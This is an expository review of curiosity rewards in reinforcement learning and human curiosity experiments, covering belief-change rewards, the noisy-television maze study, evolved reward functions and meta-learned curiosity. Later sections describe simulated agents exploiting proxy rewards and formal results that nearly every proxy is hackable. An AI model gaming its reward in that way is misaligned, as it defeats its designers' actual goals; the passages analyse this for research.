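Measuring changes in belief by their absolute size causes a different problem. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) also defined a reward equal to the total absolute change in the probabilities of all possible worlds. Noise earns no reward because it changes no beliefs. In the alarm environment, this reward leads the agent to inspect, the informative choice that count and surprise rewards made it skip. But *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* describes an environment in which the agent gets more of this reward for learning less.

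The environment has four hidden bits, which makes sixteen equally likely worlds. The agent makes one permanent choice between learning all four bits at once and learning only the first three, one at a time.

If it learns all four at once, the probability of the true world rises from 1/16 to 1, a change of 15/16. The probabilities of the other fifteen worlds each fall from 1/16 to 0, which adds another 15/16. The total is 30/16, or 1.875.

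If it learns the bits one at a time, the first bit rules out eight worlds. Each of those loses its probability of 1/16, for a total change of 1/2. The remaining eight each double from 1/16 to 1/8, which adds another 1/2, so the first bit gives a reward of 1. The second bit leaves four worlds and the third leaves two, and the same arithmetic gives a reward of 1 for each. The total reward is 3.

| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
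|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes in probability | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of absolute changes in probability | 1.875 | 3 |
| Hellinger (squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities) | 1.5 | 1.76 |

The absolute reward measures the total movement in the agent's beliefs, not the net change from start to finish. The reward for a single update is at most 2, because at most all of the probability can leave some worlds and arrive at others, and both the loss and the gain count. Learning twenty bits at once would earn just under 2, while learning them one at a time would earn 20. Information gain depends only on the agent's uncertainty at the start and the end. The agent starts with 4 bits of uncertainty and finishes with either none or 1, so it gains 4 or 3 bits, however many steps it takes.

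An agent that discounted future rewards heavily enough would choose correctly even under the absolute reward, because the second and third instalments arrive late. With discount factor γ, the instalments are worth 1 + γ + γ², which exceeds 1.875 once γ is above about 0.56. The threshold for the Hellinger reward is about 0.85. Practical systems usually have discount factors well above both thresholds.

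The agent that chose the instalments can only guess the fourth bit, and nothing it does later will reveal it. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for KL-KSA, which, as the same paper points out, covers only actions that are still available.

### A guarantee and its price

Information gain passed the four-bit test, and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* proves that this was no accident. By the test from the alarm environment, one policy is a better explorer than another if its records, given enough time, can substitute for the other's but not the other way round. Total information gain is always higher for the better explorer under four conditions:

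- There are finitely many possible worlds.
- There are finitely many actions and observations.
- The agent initially gives every world some probability above zero.
- The reward has no discount.

The first and third conditions work together. Information gain measures average uncertainty, while the ranking depends on the worst case. If each of sixteen worlds has a probability of 1/16, an average error of 0.001 means that the error in any one world is at most 0.016. So as the average error goes to zero, the worst-case error does too. With infinitely many worlds there is no smallest probability, so the average can go to zero while the error stays large in worlds that the agent considers less and less likely. That happens in the alarm environment, where inspecting and playing both eventually yield a total of 2 bits of information gain. The guarantee extends to some infinite sets of worlds, but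 they must include every world that the others approach in the limit. The alarm environment's set leaves out a machine that indicates it will ring but never does, which the other machines approach as their alarms get later and later.

The fourth condition excludes most practical agents. Suppose one action reveals a single bit immediately and nothing afterwards, while a second action reveals nothing for ten steps and then reveals both that bit and another. The second action is better exploration because it reveals everything the first does and more. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its two bits are worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, while one bit now is worth 1, so an agent maximising discounted information gain takes the first action.

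The paper also constructs a score that is higher for every better explorer, whatever the set of possible worlds. It starts from a list of experiments that an agent could have carried out from the beginning. The list is infinite, but it covers every possible experiment of finite length as closely as anyone could wish. For each experiment j, let e_j be the error that remains when someone tries to reproduce its results from the policy's records, however long those records are. The score is

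1 − Σ w_j e_j,

where the weights w_j are all positive and add up to 1. A better explorer has a smaller error on at least one experiment and a larger error on none, so its score has to be higher.

The weights matter when an agent can't learn everything. In another of the paper's examples, the agent may read either of two hidden bits but not both. Reading the first leaves an error of 1/2 on the experiment of reading the second, and vice versa, so neither choice is better exploration. If these were the only experiments on the list, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, reading the first bit would score 0.85 and reading the second 0.65. Reversing the weights would reverse the ranking. The score guarantees that the agent will not waste an opportunity, but which bit it reads depends on whoever set the weights.

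The score also cannot be calculated for every policy. Suppose two possible worlds differ in one hidden bit, and on each turn the agent can either wait or reveal the bit. For any computer program, we can define a policy that runs the program one step per turn, waits while it is running, and reveals the bit when it stops. If the program ever stops, the policy learns the bit and gets the same score as revealing it at once. If the program runs forever, the policy learns nothing and gets the same score as always waiting. An algorithm that could calculate the score of every policy could therefore be used to determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

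The proof also applies to any other score that never ranks a better explorer lower and that ranks revealing the bit above always waiting. Undiscounted information gain is such a score when the number of worlds is finite. The proof does not apply to a discounted score, because anything that happens after a long enough delay hardly affects it. For the same reason, a discounted score can favour getting the bit quickly over the patient choice.

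An algorithm can still find a good policy in a particular case. In the example, the agent should obviously reveal the bit immediately. The researchers also tested a finite version of their idea on 22 small sets of four or eight worlds, with three steps of exploration. It gave lower errors than the reward for squared changes in belief in 18 cases, tied in two and lost in two. This is modest evidence, because they designed the comparison after looking at the cases, and their method had no wins in an earlier benchmark.

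### Whether past progress predicts future progress

Learning progress and information gain both describe learning that has already happened, but an agent deciding where to look next has to predict where it will learn something. Most systems in effect assume that they will keep learning from whatever has taught them a lot recently. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask when that assumption is justified.

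A piece of data can be described with increasingly complex models. At first, each bit added to the model usually saves only one bit in the rest of the description, so the total gets no shorter. Occasionally a slightly more complex model captures a real regularity and the total drops, which counts as a breakthrough. The question is how likely another breakthrough is, given those so far.

The answer depends on which data the agent is likely to meet, and the paper considers three assumptions about this. Under the first, the data come from typing bits at random. Under the second, they come from running random programs, which makes data with hidden structure much more common. The third also penalises programs that take a long time to run.

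Under the first two assumptions, the chance of another breakthrough roughly halves with each bit of model complexity since the last one. Ignoring the correction terms in the proof, the chance is roughly 1 in 1,000 after ten bits without a breakthrough and about 1 in a million after twenty. The number and size of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter. This result fits poorly with learning-progress rewards, which are proportional to the size of the latest improvement. By this analysis, an agent choosing where to look next should give more weight to how recent the improvement was.

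If the current description is still 100 bits longer than the complexity reached so far, the expected further progress is about 2,500 times greater under the second assumption than under the first, and practically zero under the third. Herrmann and Schmidhuber report that experiments with three very simple kinds of computer confirm the trends. However, the proofs convert model complexity into running time with a function that grows faster than any computable one, so most of the running times they cover are physically impossible. The proofs also concern typical data, but some data yield a breakthrough only after a very long period without one, and an agent that follows the rule would usually have given up on such data by then.

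## Human curiosity and random stimuli

Human curiosity was not engineered, yet experiments show that people also return, in some circumstances, to random events they cannot learn to predict. New sights and the hope of a prize seem to attract them more than unpredictability itself, so the experiments only partly support the common view that people do not get stuck on such events. One reason for this view, given in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information*, is that people's interest rises with novelty only up to a point and then falls, whereas many artificial rewards keep growing with the size of the surprise.

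### A maze with fifty random pictures

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built a close human equivalent of the noisy television. They recruited 63 people through the website of EPFL, a Swiss university, and analysed the results of 57. Each participant saw a picture on a screen with three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk led to another picture. The pictures were the 61 states of a maze whose layout the participants did not know:

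- Six pictures formed a path to the prizes. On each, one disk led a step forward and another led to a trap. The third disk did nothing, except on the fourth picture, where it led into the random region.
- Two pictures were traps. The only way out led back to the start of the path.
- Fifty pictures made up the random region, which contained no prizes. One disk always led back to the fourth picture of the path, and the other two led to another of the fifty, chosen at random.
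- Three pictures were prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs.

The participants had to find a prize five times, starting near the beginning of the path each time. They knew there were three prizes and what each was worth, but the path led to the same prize practically every time, because the chance of reaching either of the others was around one in a hundred million. The researchers picked that prize at random for each participant. Among the people they analysed, 21 kept finding the 2-franc prize, 19 the 3-franc prize and 17 the 4-franc prize.

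Someone who had found 4 francs knew that nothing better existed and could collect each remaining prize in at most six clicks. Someone who had found 2 francs had a reason to keep looking, because finding the 4-franc prize in all four remaining rounds would have earned them 8 francs more.

The researchers also made sure that every participant encountered the random region. Whichever disk someone first clicked on the fourth picture became the one that led there. The first visit therefore didn't indicate curiosity, but participants chose whether to go back.

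### What the participants did

During the first search, the participants had no indication of whether they were getting closer to a prize. They still learned to avoid the traps, and the share of their time spent there fell by about 14 percentage points between the first half of the search and the second. The share spent in the random region, which was also a dead end, rose by about the same amount.

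In the remaining rounds, people who had found a smaller prize searched for longer and spent more time in the random region, and both measures had a correlation of about −0.5 with the prize's value. The 2-franc group's searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth. The data favoured "no trend" over "some trend" by 3.7 to 1, which is moderate evidence from 21 people. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring the random region, although they had already found the best prize.

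The 2-franc group had good reason to search, since better prizes did exist and the random region was a natural place to look for them. Seeing all fifty pictures would take about 225 random draws on average, so nobody could quickly rule out a hidden prize. Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that continuing to search was rational, but they argue that people spent too much of the search in the random region. An ideal agent seeking information gain would have learned how the region behaved and visited it less and less.

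The 4-franc group provides better evidence of distraction because its members had nothing to gain, although the only downside of extra clicks was lost time.

The results may even understate the distraction. The researchers excluded two people who did not finish and four who took more than three times their group's average number of clicks after the first round, which they took as a sign of inattention. Three of those four were in the 4-franc group. If any of the four were absorbed in the random region, the researchers removed the most extreme cases of the behaviour they were studying.

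People might also have wandered because they had forgotten the way. To check this, the researchers gave each participant a sheet of pictures at the end and asked them to draw the connections. Each link on the route from the traps to the last picture before the prize was drawn correctly by at least three quarters of the participants, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route.

The sheet also included one picture from the random region and one that nobody had seen before. About 28 per cent of participants linked the random picture to the fourth picture of the path, and nobody linked the unfamiliar one to that picture. Half of those who drew the correct link had never made that jump, so they had apparently understood that the disk could lead anywhere in the region. Poor learning therefore does not seem to explain why people kept going back, although the drawings show only what they knew after the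 last round.

### Why novelty fitted best

The researchers then compared four simulated learners that differed only in their curiosity reward. One was rewarded for novelty, one for surprise and one for information gain, while the fourth had no curiosity reward. The researchers fitted each learner to the choices of two thirds of the participants and tested how well it predicted the choices of the rest. The novelty learner predicted best in all three prize groups, and the information-gain learner came second overall. The novelty learner correctly predicted more than 40 per cent of clicks in the first round and more than 60 per cent in the last, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

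Novelty here means how rare a picture is among everything the participant has seen. This reward need not fade, unlike a bonus that shrinks with every visit. Even if someone never left the random region, each picture would make up only a fiftieth of what they saw, so it would stay fairly novel.

The fit doesn't show that people's brains compute novelty. The model had 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a summary of the data rather than a confident account of how people think. An earlier conference poster by Modirshanechi (2023) suggests that people rely on strategies such as novelty seeking because they take little computation, even though they aren't optimal.

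Novelty seeking can also work very well. Four years earlier, members of the same group had tested 12 people in a smaller maze with no random region. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) reports that these people needed 118 clicks on average to find the goal, whereas random clicking would have taken about 10,000. Participants kept falling into the traps, so the trap pictures soon became familiar, while the pictures nearest the goal remained the rarest. Seeking rare pictures therefore led people towards the goal. When the later experiment added a random region, the same strategy could also lead people there, which did not help them find the goal.

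### People who follow their progress

Two other experiments found that people pay attention to how much they are learning. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 382 people who played an online guessing game. Players chose among four families of cartoon monsters, guessed which of two foods a monster liked, and immediately found out whether they were right. In three families, the monster's appearance determined its food, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the food was random, so nobody could learn to predict it.

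After 15 practice guesses on each family, everyone made 250 guesses on families of their own choice. The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible about all four families, because a test would follow. The other group could play as they liked. The groups divided their guesses as follows:

| Family | Told to learn for a test (%) | Free to play (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest rule | 20.6 | 33.0 |
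| Easy rule with an irrelevant feature | 19.3 | 21.4 |
| Hardest rule | 23.2 | 22.2 |
| Random | 36.9 | 23.4 |

The free players neither favored nor avoided the random family, and on average they spent about 59 guesses on it. Those told to learn spent about 92. The instruction made people more likely to work at something unlearnable, presumably because a family they kept getting wrong seemed to need the most practice.

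The researchers modelled the choices using each player's recent success rate, recent change in success rate, or both. The model with both fitted best for 71 per cent of the players who expected a test and 74 per cent of the others. This is evidence that people respond to progress, but the weight they gave it varied widely between individuals and averaged close to zero in both groups.

The researchers also compared players whose choices mainly followed progress with players who mainly sought out families they often got wrong. From about the 80th guess, the players who sought out errors increasingly chose the random family over the hardest learnable one. Only 35 per cent of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 64 per cent of those who followed progress. The researchers sorted players by the choices they had made, so this comparison cannot show that following progress caused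 the better results. The results do match the theory that a learner who tracks progress wastes less time on noise.

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) had 55 students play hide-and-seek with three characters. The student picked a character, guessed where it would reappear from behind a hedge, then saw where it did. Each character had a favourite spot but strayed from it at random. One strayed widely but seldom changed its favourite spot, another strayed little but changed it often, and the third was in between. The students could switch characters at any time and earned nothing for good guesses.

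Students were less likely to switch characters while their predictions were improving. An increase of one standard deviation in progress lowered the odds of switching by about 12 per cent. When they did switch, one standard deviation in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected progress, though the preference for novelty weakened as the game went on. Students tended to like the noisiest character least, and their predictions of its position did not improve.

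This study measures progress by comparing the errors on just two successive guesses, so a lucky guess after a bad one counts as progress even if the student has learned nothing. Some students may therefore have stayed because they had just done well, not because they were learning. Earlier evidence was also less favourable. Poli and colleagues note that in a 2014 experiment with 64 games, people's own reports of their progress did not predict which game they chose next. Their choices followed difficulty and novelty instead.

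Young children seem to combine the two motives as well. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found that 102 four-year-olds playing a similar game preferred characters that were more novel and offered more learning progress. But novelty may also attract young children simply by capturing their attention, even when they aren't seeking information. *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom‐Up Manner* separated how new something looked from how uncertain children were about it, and found that a new appearance alone made them explore more.

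### Why the experiments disagree

Modirshanechi and colleagues expect their conclusion about information gain to hold for learning progress too, because both rewards fade once there is nothing left to learn. The other two experiments appear to contradict this, but people were doing different things in them.

| | Modirshanechi and colleagues | Ten and colleagues | Poli and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
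| People analysed | 57 | 382 | 55 |
| Task | Find a prize in a maze | Guess monsters' food | Guess where a character will reappear |
| Payment | 2 to 4 francs per prize | 1 dollar, whatever the result | Course credit |
| Feedback | None until a prize | After every guess | After every guess |
| Random part | Fifty pictures in random order | One unlearnable family | Noise in every character, but none wholly random |
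| What predicted choices | Novelty | Success rate and progress | Progress for staying, novelty and expected progress for switching |

In the two guessing games, people made explicit predictions and saw at once how accurate the predictions were, so they could easily notice their progress. In the maze, they were looking for a prize and nobody asked them to predict anything.

The random parts also differed. A click in the random region of the maze could bring up a picture the participant had never seen. Ten's random monsters varied in only two features, so players soon saw few new ones, although the monsters' food preferences stayed unpredictable. Players who could choose freely spent no more than an even share of their time on that family. This suggests that people in the maze may have been looking for new pictures rather than randomness. A direct test would have to vary novelty and unpredictability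 separately within the same task.

### When curiosity is rational

Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, offer an explanation of why people sometimes seek novelty and sometimes prefer what they already half understand. They treat curiosity as a way of preparing for the future. Let p be the probability that a person will later have to deal with a certain thing, and c the probability that they would respond correctly. The value of everything the person knows is then the sum of p × c over all such things. With each exposure, c rises quickly at first and then more slowly:

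c = 1 − e^(−γh),

where h is the number of past exposures and γ is how fast the person learns about that thing. A rational person should be most curious about whatever would add most value with one more exposure. This makes curiosity equal to

pγe^(−γh).

If past experience doesn't help predict what will come up next, p is unrelated to h. Curiosity is then highest at h = 0, so the person should seek novelty. But if common things tend to recur, p grows in proportion to h, and curiosity is proportional to γhe^(−γh). This peaks at h = 1/γ, when the person would respond correctly about 63 per cent of the time. Curiosity is lower for things they have rarely met, which are unlikely to matter, and for very common things, about which they have little left to learn. Dubey and Griffiths give the example that someone in San Francisco has little reason to wonder about the weather in Kakamega, a town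 in Kenya, until a new job requires moving there.

They tested this on 303 people, who rated their confidence about 40 trivia questions and could then reveal each answer by waiting ten seconds. Ten questions would come up again, with an 8-cent bonus for each correct answer. Some participants knew that these would mostly be questions they had felt confident about, and they were most likely to reveal answers when they were moderately confident. Others knew that every question was equally likely to return, and they were most likely to reveal the answers they were least sure of.

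In a second experiment with 209 people, participants practised three puzzles of different difficulty before a bonus round. They spent more time on the hardest puzzle when it had an 80 per cent chance of appearing in that round than when all three were equally likely.

Both results fit the theory, but the bonuses make it hard to say how much of the behaviour came from curiosity. Dubey and Griffiths deliberately define curiosity as any search for information, whatever its motive, so a student who revises only what will be in the exam would count as curious.

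The formula also implies that a rational person would have no interest in pure static. Nobody can learn to predict static, so γ is zero and so is curiosity, however likely static is to appear. But people have to estimate γ and p, and their estimates can be wrong. Ten's players could not know at the start that one family was unlearnable. Those who expected a test on all four families also had reason to think they would need to know about that family, which could explain their 92 guesses.

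Other people can also exploit such errors deliberately. Dubey and Griffiths give British detective dramas as an example. Knowing who committed a fictional murder is useless, but knowing which of your real acquaintances was a killer would be extremely valuable, and good acting makes the fictional case feel similar. They call this "maladaptive curiosity" and compare the dramas to doughnuts, which appeal to a taste for sugar and fat that helped our ancestors survive.

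### How far the resemblance goes

Modirshanechi and colleagues note that their maze experiment was closer to changing channels than to watching static, because people could act to bring up new and varied pictures, much as Burda's simulated agent could with its remote control. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would watch static.

They instead compare the 4-franc group to people who scroll endlessly through short videos when they have better things to do. The comparison is plausible, but unlike random noise, the videos can be funny or informative, and the company running the feed usually selects them to suit the viewer.

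The human detours were also limited by design. The researchers made the same disk always lead out of the random region so that nobody would get lost, and the session ended with the fifth prize. An artificial agent with no task reward has no such endpoint and may stay at its television for as long as it runs. A short laboratory session cannot show whether a person would eventually tire of the fifty pictures. People may also get bored less reliably than one might expect. *Satisfying Our Curiosity Makes Us More Curious, Not Less* (2026), the Zuckerman Institute's interview with the neuroscientists Daphna Shohamy and Yaniv Abir, reports that satisfying curiosity increases it.

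The size of the prize affected how much people explored. Their situation resembles that of an artificial agent whose task reward competes with its curiosity reward, but the prize also makes their motives harder to separate. The 2-franc group may have been looking for money more than for new pictures. Modirshanechi and colleagues caution that people who explore without expecting a prize may have different motives.

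Charging for each click might have shortened the detours, but Modirshanechi and colleagues did not do so because it would have complicated the comparison with the noisy television. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* found that people were no less curious when they expected an answer to take more time and effort. If that is also true in the maze, a charge might stop people from returning to the random region without reducing their desire to return.

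The maze experiment does not yet appear to have a published replication or reply. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) reports a broader comparison of adults, children and artificial agents in Crafter, a game similar to *Minecraft*. People who explored more successfully tended to visit a wider variety of states and to have more influence over their surroundings. In both people and agents, variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while influence kept growing. This suggests that people and agents can explore in similar ways when a world has plenty to discover, but the study measured progress in the game, not how strongly randomness attracted the players.

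## Proxy rewards, designed and evolved

Natural selection gave people curiosity and engineers built it into artificial agents, yet both people and agents can keep returning to random pictures that teach them nothing. This may be because curiosity is, in both cases, a proxy that usually leads to something useful but sometimes doesn't.

A proxy requires a rewarded quantity, a goal, and someone or something that selected the quantity for the sake of the goal. A school that pays teachers according to test scores chose the scores to promote learning. Older children tend to know more and to have bigger feet, but shoe size isn't a proxy for learning unless somebody rewards it to promote learning. Prediction error is a proxy in a curious agent because researchers chose to reward it to encourage exploration.

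The selector can be a process without intentions, such as natural selection. It selected a liking for sweet food for the sake of reproduction, in the sense that the liking spread because it helped animals reproduce. Someone who thinks only a mind can act for the sake of a goal will want a narrower definition, under which evolved likings are not proxies.

*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives practical reasons why proxies rarely match their goals. People have to construct them with limited time and resources, and without knowing the long-term results. Journal editors, for example, would like to know whether a study will replicate, but they have to decide whether to publish it before anyone can find out. For an agent that has to learn, a proxy can work better than the goal, even when the goal itself could be rewarded.

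### Selecting a reward function by its results

Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, treat the reward function as something that evolution selects. They start with a fitness function F, which gives a single score to an agent's whole lifetime, such as its number of offspring. The agent doesn't learn from F. It learns from a reward function r, and the framework judges r by the lifetimes it produces:

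1. Draw an environment at random from those the agent might face.
2. Put a new agent there and let it learn from r for a lifetime.
3. Score the history h of that lifetime with F.
4. Repeat, and average the scores.

The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average:

r* = arg max E[F(h)],

where the maximum is over all the reward functions that the agent could have, and E is the average over environments and lifetimes. There are two searches, one inside the other. The agent looks for a good policy in its own environment, while evolution looks for a reward function that works across environments.

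One candidate is the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent exactly when its fitness increases, so r* can never do worse than that reward. Because real learners have limits, r* can do better. In the ten-junction maze, an agent whose fitness is the number of times it reaches the exit would usually learn nothing from the fitness-based reward in a lifetime of 1,000 attempts. A reward for unfamiliar junctions would help it from the start. With billions of attempts, the fitness-based reward would probably do just as well.

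Singh's team quote a similar argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. A person who fully understood how the world works would do best by simply wanting as many descendants as possible. A person who lacks that understanding benefits from wanting intermediate things such as food and sex.

### Boxes, worms and water

The 2010 paper tests the idea in a 6×6 grid divided by barriers into four smaller areas. Two of the corners contain boxes, whose positions change only between lifetimes. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat in the next step or the food escapes. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness and satisfies its hunger for one step.

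The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which gave a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and box positions. In one condition, lifetimes lasted 10,000 steps and the boxes contained food throughout. In the other, lifetimes lasted 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half. These were the best reward functions:

| Situation | Reward with food throughout | Reward with food only in the second half |
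|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both winning rewards are highest for eating, but they also favour opening a box. In the longer lifetimes, opening a box still brings a penalty, but of 0.01 instead of 0.05. This difference was enough to make the agent "play" with the boxes for the 10,000 steps when they were empty, so it already knew how to find and open them when the food arrived. An agent with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that boxes led to food.

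The winning reward also led the agent to go back and forth between the two boxes, whereas an agent with the fitness-based reward mostly waited by one box for it to close. Going back and forth usually yields more meals because the walk takes fewer than ten steps on average and a box takes about ten to close.

Agents with some of the losing reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat. They exploited a reward for opening boxes much as other agents exploit a reward for prediction errors. The search rejected these reward functions because it scored them by how many times the agents ate.

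Opening a box is not quite curiosity, since these rewards don't fade as the boxes become familiar. The paper's second experiment comes closer. A bird lives in a 3×3 grid with three dead-end corridors, and a worm is hidden at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans using a model of the world that it learns as it goes, but the model has no memory of where the bird has just looked. The candidate rewards had the form

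r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term is therefore a reward for doing something it hasn't done recently.

| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

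Rewarding the bird only for eating worked far worse than giving it no reward. Its model led it to expect food where it had found food before, so it got stuck. The best reward gave novelty nearly seven times the weight of eating, which kept the bird searching the corridors in turn.

Engineers sometimes restrict themselves to bonuses that provably leave the best policy unchanged. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out that no such bonus could have solved the bird's problem, because the best policy it could work out from the fitness-based reward left it stuck. The novelty reward compensated for a defect in the learner, and a bird that remembered which corridors it had just checked would presumably have needed that reward less.

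In both experiments, a search found the reward, but the researchers had chosen which rewards it could find. They included the state of the boxes so that a reward for playing with them was possible, and they added the recency term because they expected systematic exploration to help.

### A continuum from eating to play

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), an earlier paper from the group, applied the framework to thirst. The agent's fitness rose only when it ate, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. Out of 3,240 reward functions, every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. When the agent was hungry, the best function gave it 0.04 less reward per step if it was also thirsty. Some other functions rewarded relief from thirst so much that the agent didn't eat often enough.

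Thirst is a textbook case of extrinsic motivation and playing with boxes looks intrinsic, but the same kind of search produced both rewards because both led to more meals. The 2010 paper therefore concludes that there are "no hard and fast features" separating intrinsic from extrinsic reward. The difference is how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success. Sex contributes more directly than childhood play, but both only predict success. Barto, Singh and Lewis add in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that the complexity of the connection also matters.

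The experiments support the claim about origins better than the claim that no sharp line exists. Under Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, a reward is intrinsic if it depends on comparing information regardless of its meaning. This definition still divides these cases. The bird's recency reward is intrinsic and the penalty for thirst is extrinsic. The reward for opening boxes would also be extrinsic, because it depends on the sensor reading being about a box. Two rewards can have the same evolutionary origin and still differ in what they measure. The continuum also has no scale, so it is hard to say whether exploring an unfamiliar room is more or less direct than making friends.

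### Almost every proxy is hackable

The boxes experiment found some rewards that agents could exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy avoids this. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

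J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises one measure and lowers the other. Suppose someone wants a robot to clean three rooms that matter equally but rewards it only for the attic. The robot earns more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but the owner would prefer the two rooms clean. If the robot is rewarded equally for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, provided it simply either cleans a room or doesn't.

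That proviso is essential. A stochastic policy can choose its actions at random, with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two reward functions are unhackable over all stochastic policies, then either one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies in the same order. Any useful simplification of the goal can therefore be hacked when all stochastic policies are allowed.

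For example, suppose that at each step an agent watches television with probability x, explores with probability y, and otherwise does nothing. Its designer cares only about exploration, so the true value per step is y. As a proxy, the designer gives a curiosity reward of 2 for exploring and 1 for watching, which averages x + 2y per step. Exploring all the time is best by both measures. But if the agent changes from x = 0.2 and y = 0.5 to x = 0.5 and y = 0.4, its curiosity reward rises from 1.2 to 1.3 while its exploration falls from 0.5 to 0.4. To rule out every change that raises the reward but reduces exploration, the designer must give watching the same reward as doing nothing, and then the proxy ranks all policies just as the goal does.

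The general proof is similar. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for all state-action pairs, each weighted by how often the policy leads to that pair. Its values under the true and proxy rewards are therefore both linear in these frequencies. Unless the two values increase in exactly the same direction, some small change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

The proxy and the designer can still disagree even if we consider only policies that earn nearly the maximum. In the example, watching 10 per cent of the time and exploring 90 per cent earns 1.9, while exploring 92 per cent and otherwise doing nothing earns 1.84. The designer prefers the second policy because it explores more, although it earns less. The loss here is tiny, however, and the theorem doesn't address the size of the loss.

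Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies can make the proxy unhackable. If the agent must always watch, always explore or always do nothing, the proxy gives these policies 1, 2 and 0, and the goal gives them 0, 1 and 0. The proxy ranks watching above doing nothing, which the goal treats as equal, but it never reverses the goal's ranking. Skalse's team prove that some unhackable proxy of this sort exists for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this second theorem. If the policies' frequencies all lie on one straight line, any reward function must rank them in one order, in the opposite order or all equally, so no proxy can differ from the goal only by being less precise. The same paper also derives the first theorem from a more general theory.

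*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but "particularly strict". The definition treats the two reward functions symmetrically, so a proxy counts as hackable even if the only reversals involve excellent behaviour that earns little proxy reward. Skalse and colleagues note that training on the proxy is very unlikely to produce such behaviour, just as a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from a guarantee that an agent will hack it.

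The theorem also does not directly cover curiosity rewards. It assumes finitely many states and a reward that depends only on the current state and action, whereas prediction errors and visit counts depend on what the agent has already seen. Treating each possible history of a limited lifetime as a separate state would bring such rewards within the theorem, but the policies would then have to respond to whole histories, which few practical agents fully do.

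Even with these limits, the result changes what we can infer from an exploit, because proxies can normally be exploited to some degree. How much harm this does depends on the agent and its environment. The theorem compares two reward functions regardless of where either came from, so even the best reward function for the learner in the boxes experiment is hackable, unless it happens to rank every policy exactly as the number of meals does.

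### Curiosity rewards that nobody wrote

The 2010 search only chose numbers for a fixed formula, but later researchers have let programs search for the formula too. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) assembled a language of building blocks such as neural networks, memory buffers and distance measures. The language can express three published curiosity rewards, including random network distillation. Limiting programs to at most seven operations left about 52,000 valid, distinct candidates. The team tested half of them, using 13 days of processor time, on an agent that moved around a simulated room, and scored each candidate by how many different squares the agent visited.

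The winner needs only five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's latest action from the state that followed, and gives a large reward when the prediction changes sharply from one state to the next. Thirteen of the best 16 programs were variants of this one. The other three used a more complicated idea that the researchers had trouble understanding. As far as they knew, nobody had proposed either method before.

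The team also used the best 16 programs to train two simulated walking robots, where they performed about as well as the three published methods and much better than constant or random rewards. But the search had scored programs by how many squares the agent visited in a plain room, so it did not test whether a noisy television would distract the agent.

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used a neural network as the reward function. The network takes the agent's whole history as input and outputs a reward at each step. Training adjusts the network to increase the total task reward that agents collect over a lifetime, though the agents learn only from the network's output.

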